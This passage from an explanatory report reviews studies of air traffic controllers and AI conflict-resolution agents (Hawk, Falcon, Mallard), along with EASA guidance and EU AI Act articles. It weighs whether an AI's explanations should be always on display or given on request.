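*Bahel and colleagues excluded a few outliers and incomplete recordings from the last two rows.*

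The difference in learning is large for such a small change to the software, and the result needs replicating because there were so few students. Most of the gain in attention seems to have come from opening the page automatically. Only ten students received the message asking them to reconsider, and seven of them closed the explanation anyway.

Of the nine students who never pressed the button, four saw no need for an explanation, three hadn't noticed the button, and two didn't want to be distracted from the puzzle. Some of them might have used a better-designed button.

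The eye-tracking data also bear on the prediction that people read an explanation more carefully if they asked for it. Students who opened the first page themselves looked at it for an average of 13 seconds per hint, compared with 12 seconds for those who received it automatically. This is only weak evidence that asking makes little difference, because the first average covers just six students.

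Students who got the explanations automatically tended to find them more distracting and confusing, though the difference was not significant. The explanation window covered part of the puzzle they were solving. A window like this in a control room could hide an aircraft.

The experiment can't show that tailoring works better than giving everyone the same design, because all the students had the traits that the automatic version was meant for. A test of tailoring would also include students without those traits and check whether they do better with the button. Another limitation is that the experiment used questionnaires to identify the traits, and the software did not detect them itself. The software was also designed to teach, so a student who spends half a minute on an explanation is using it as intended, while an operator who does the same may be neglecting another task.

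An operator's need for explanation may change with experience, even if their traits stay the same. The insolvency experts and their junior colleagues wanted different explanations, so settings chosen for a new controller could be wrong a year later. Two people who share a workstation could also see different displays, which would make shift handovers harder.

Within one tutoring session, students looked at the first page of the explanation for roughly 5 to 40 seconds the first few times it appeared, and for less than 5 seconds by the fourth. Bahel and colleagues suggest tracking attention and switching to explanations on request once it declines. That is sensible for students who have already learned what the page says. An operator's attention may decline for the same reason, or because the automation has been right for so long that checking seems pointless. In the second case, hiding the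 explanation would remove one of the few remaining prompts to check.

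## What do air traffic controllers and regulators ask for?

Controllers mostly want short explanations during live traffic, with more detail when they ask for it and a fuller account afterwards. In its guidance, the European aviation regulator similarly asks designers to let people request further detail, but also to inform people before some automatic actions. Neither that guidance nor the EU's AI Act settles whether an explanation should stay on display or wait for a request.

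An air traffic controller keeps the aircraft in one sector of airspace safely apart by giving pilots instructions called clearances, such as a new heading or altitude. Two aircraft are in conflict when they are on course to come too close. Several research groups are building AI that detects conflicts and proposes clearances to resolve them.

### What eight controllers wanted explained

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed controllers (ATCOs) from four countries. The controllers averaged 7.8 years in air traffic control, and three were also instructors. Each imagined handling a busy sector when an AI detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The researchers then went through 11 goals the controller might have and asked whether each would call for an explanation.

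| Controller's goal or situation | Wanted an explanation (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Finding out why the AI treated two similar conflicts differently | 6 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the AI | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 3 (2 of them on request) |
| Acting on advice they already agree with | 1 (on request) |

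The controllers also wanted explanations when they suspected that advice was unsafe or biased, for example if the AI favoured one of two equally urgent aircraft.

More controllers wanted explanations for paperwork and talking to supervisors than for any other goal, but they ranked these two as the least important of the 11 goals and safety as the most important. The number of controllers who want an explanation is therefore a poor guide to where one would help most. With only eight controllers, though, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant.

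During live traffic, controllers saw little use for an explanation once they had made up their minds. Those who agreed with the advice felt they already knew the reasons for it, and one said the same about advice they had rejected. Controllers were more interested in explanations when the AI might have detected something they had missed. One said an explanation could completely change their decision.

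Asking only in those cases would save time, but if a controller and the AI had both overlooked a third aircraft, the controller would have no reason to ask.

For live work, one controller suggested a "Why?" button that shows a line of text or highlights the relevant traffic on the radar. Others wanted to switch explanations on and off, and to see a few keywords instead of full sentences. One preferred text or pictures because speech is easy to mishear. After a shift, controllers wanted more detail, including replays of the radar picture.

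Fennedy and colleagues conclude that live operations need on-demand explanations. Their evidence is about what controllers expect to want, since nobody in the study used such a system. The interviews also suggest that controllers might hesitate to ask for explanations, because trainees sometimes hold back questions for fear of looking foolish to an instructor. Software might remove that worry, unless controllers know that someone will later review their requests.

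In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2026) describe a European project, ARTIMATION, that showed controllers working prototypes with three versions of an AI's solution to a conflict. The first gave only the solution, the second added a map of the good and bad routes the algorithm had explored, and the third went through the solution step by step with alternatives. Controllers preferred the first because of time pressure. They thought explanations would help in initial training, but in live operations they wanted them hidden by default and still accessible.

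In another project, MAHALO, controllers accepted advice more readily when it matched their own way of working than when it came with more explanation. But acceptance and preference are weak evidence about safety. In the meal experiment described earlier, people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

### Watching two AI agents run a sector

Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching two AI agents direct traffic in a simulated sector (*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, November 2026). The study is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The findings are preliminary, and the paper does not give the number of controllers.

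Hawk, the simpler agent, follows rules and plans only the next clearance. Falcon uses optimisation to plan routes for many aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display put coloured circles around the "relevant" aircraft, the ones that limit what the selected one can safely do. Falcon's display also drew the planned routes as magenta lines. With both agents, a scrolling list showed current and recent clearances.

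The circles let controllers see that Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another. Hawk had marked an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the faster aircraft was gaining by only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that speed it would take 25 minutes to close a gap of 5 nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation.

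In another mistake, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft called AKK8 when, in the controllers' view, it could have gone back to following its own route. They called this "over controlling" and said they didn't understand it. A circle shows which traffic the agent took into account, but not why the agent failed to give a clearance.

Falcon's planned routes gave the controllers more information but were harder to take in. One controller described the display as "a lot to interpret", with "pluses and minuses" to both agents. The two agents' circles also mean different things. Hawk circles aircraft that risk coming too close to the selected one. Falcon first circles the aircraft that affect the selected one's most efficient route, then others that affect those aircraft. A controller who had learned Hawk's circles could therefore misread Falcon's.

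*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), another Bluebird paper, deals with this by requiring developers to check what "relevant" means for each agent separately. It also requires agents to show their plans, because planning is a key skill in controllers' basic training.

Seeing an agent's reasoning did not make controllers trust it. They judged the agent by the standards they would apply to a colleague, and it often fell short. One controller described a growing "negativity" as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues call this calibrating trust through experience. But an agent can be safe and still lose controllers' trust by working in a way they consider unprofessional, in which case their trust would depend more on its style than on its reliability.

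The controllers were also only watching, with no traffic of their own to manage, so it is unclear whether they would have had time to question TomJet's circle while talking to pilots. The sessions do show that experienced people can use a simple visual cue to find a fault in an agent's reasoning, which many of the student experiments did not establish.

### Operational and engineering transparency

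Designers could cut down a display like Falcon's by separating what a controller needs to manage traffic from what a developer needs to understand the software. Zou and Borst call the first operational transparency and the second engineering transparency. They developed the distinction for a system that routes drones around an airport under a person's supervision.

Suppose the system reroutes a medical drone because a passenger aircraft is about to land. Operational transparency covers the new route, its purpose and its expected result, such as how close the drone will come to the aircraft. Engineering transparency covers how the algorithm found the route, including the other routes it tried, how it scored each one and the order of its search. Zou and Borst use the term domain transparency for information that serves both purposes, such as the drone's battery range. The operator can use the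 range to see which routes are possible, and it also limits where the algorithm searches.

In one survey, 12 licensed controllers and 12 drone experts answered questions about 20 pieces of operational and engineering information. They generally preferred operational to engineering transparency when the automation was working normally, and considered transparency especially important when it failed.

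The distinction therefore doesn't neatly separate two groups of people. Zou and Borst argue that after a failure, an operator may need engineering details to find out what went wrong. But survey respondents decide what they would like to know without having to keep a drone away from a landing aircraft at the same time.

### A replay for after the event

Engineering details are easier to use when the reader isn't also controlling traffic. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) describe a step-by-step replay of an agent's decisions for people to review after a scenario. They consider that much detail excessive for routine operations.

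The agent, Mallard, is designed for airspace where aircraft follow fixed lanes. Its method shows why a full record would be so long:

1. Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic, including cases with different winds, slow pilot responses and lost radio contact.
2. It takes the earliest predicted conflict and traces it to the planned action that causes it.
3. It tries the first suitable solution from a ranked list, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes, and simulates the whole sector again.
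4. If that creates another conflict, it tries to solve the new one too, up to three changes deep.
5. If it finds no safe plan, it goes back and tries the next solution on the list.

If we assume five possible solutions to each conflict, Mallard could test 155 changed plans (5 + 25 + 125) before stopping without a solution. It repeats the cycle every few seconds. During live traffic, a controller might need only the conflict, the chosen solution and the condition that triggers the next clearance. A reviewer could use the rest to find out why Mallard rejected a solution that a controller would have chosen.

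Kent and colleagues report early walkthroughs with British controllers and tests on simplified traffic. The results suggest that Mallard's choices resemble expert reasoning, but neither the walkthroughs nor the tests measured whether people who study a replay supervise the agent better next time.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its most detailed guidance on explanations in March 2024, in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. EASA's definition of explainability, as quoted by Fennedy and colleagues, covers understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing".

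Like Zou and Borst, EASA separates explanations for people using a system from those for people developing or investigating it. How much explanation users need depends on the system's role. A tool that slightly improves an existing display needs no new explanation, while one that proposes a route must help the user decide whether to accept it. For systems that work in a team with people, EASA expects designers to weigh operational needs and level of detail against the mental effort of processing an explanation.

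The guidance turns these ideas into numbered objectives for the company seeking approval. The ones most relevant to delivery are:

| Objective | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-13 | Set the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the detail, if the system can be customised |
| EXP-15 | Decide when explanations are available, considering time pressure, users' needs and the effect on operations |
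| EXP-16 | Let users get an explanation, or more detail, on request |
| EXP-19 | Inform users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act |

Under EXP-13, EASA warns that a detailed explanation can have a "significant cognitive cost", while one that is too brief can leave the user with too little understanding. It suggests short explanations when time is critical and more detailed ones when workload is low. But the objectives set no limits on reading time or workload, so designers still have to determine those limits themselves.

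EASA's advice on trust is more questionable. EASA notes that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while doubtful users may ask for more. That probably describes what people want, but using it as a design rule could withhold evidence from the operators most likely to accept a mistake. By contrast, at some settings, the controller in the armour game described earlier showed its most detailed evidence when a person's trust was probably high.

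EASA says the system should inform users before it does something that affects the operation. Its example is an AI that can lower an aircraft's landing gear. The crew should know beforehand, because lowering the gear affects how the aircraft performs and could startle them. As with MCAS on the 737 MAX, the crew should get this information without having to ask. The system could still wait for a request before explaining why it is lowering the gear.

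Other explanations can come afterwards, automatically or when the user asks. EASA also counts what users learn in training as "latent" explainability, because it lets them work out for themselves why the system acted.

EASA's guidance is inconsistent about whether users need explanations in time-critical situations. Under EXP-13, they need concise ones, but under EXP-15 and EXP-16, EASA says they would neither need nor benefit from an explanation in real time. These could both be right for different cases, since a controller with two minutes to resolve a conflict can read a line of text and a pilot with five seconds to avoid a collision can't. EASA doesn't specify which time-critical situations call for an explanation.

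### The drafts that followed

Issue 2 is not law, and its foreword describes the objectives as a first set, not definitive guidance. EASA has since moved towards binding rules with two documents, both of which it still described as proposals in September 2026.

EASA issued Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation through detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and its subjects include human factors. The consultation was due to last three months.

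EASA planned a second notice for 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying the notice would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, lists the first notice among the agency's recent work but does not mention a second.

EASA published the other document, Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, and more advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent. In early December, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still called it "Proposed Issue 3". Issue 2 is therefore still the firmer reference on explanations for a company designing a display in late 2026, although the final rules may differ.

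### What the AI Act adds

Two articles of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, are relevant to explanations from high-risk systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A deployer is usually the organisation using the system, such as an electricity company, not the individual operator. The article also requires instructions for use that describe the system's capabilities and limitations and, where relevant, help deployers interpret its output. Much of this information can go in a manual or a training course.

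Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions this risk particularly for systems that give information or recommendations for people's decisions, as most aids in this field do.

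Operators can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. A company could warn them in training, put a notice on the screen or show evidence that exposes errors, and the article doesn't specify which. The experiments on error detection suggest that showing evidence is most likely to work, provided the operator can check it against something independent.

These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, the National Law Review reported (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

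Articles 13 and 14 of the Act do not apply directly to aircraft and air traffic systems covered by EASA's own legislation, but Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules. EASA's proposals therefore matter more to the designer of a controller's display than either of the two dates.

### Do the rules settle the choice?

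Air traffic controllers and regulators don't ask specifically for always-on or on-demand explanations, but EASA's guidance would make some designs hard to defend. For example, a company building an AI that proposes clearances and can send routine ones to pilots by itself might consider three displays.

| Display | How it fits Issue 2 |
|---|---|
| Full explanation always visible, with nothing more to request | Conflicts with EXP-16 unless the display already holds everything a user might need, in which case it may be too long for EXP-13 |
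| Nothing visible until the controller presses "Why?" | Meets EXP-16, but the system still has to announce consequential actions and unsafe conditions |
| Short reason always visible, with more on request | Can meet all of these objectives |

The third display fits the guidance most easily and is close to what the controllers described, but the guidance doesn't require it. A company could meet the same objectives with a "Why?" button and separate alerts, or with a system that adjusts the detail to the situation, which EASA explicitly allows.

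The AI Act gives companies even more choice of display. Any of the three displays could satisfy Articles 13 and 14 if the people overseeing the system can interpret its output and override it. Under either set of rules, a company would need evidence from controllers at work that its display lets them do both. EXP-16 requires that users be able to ask for an explanation, but it includes no test of whether they ask when the advice is wrong.
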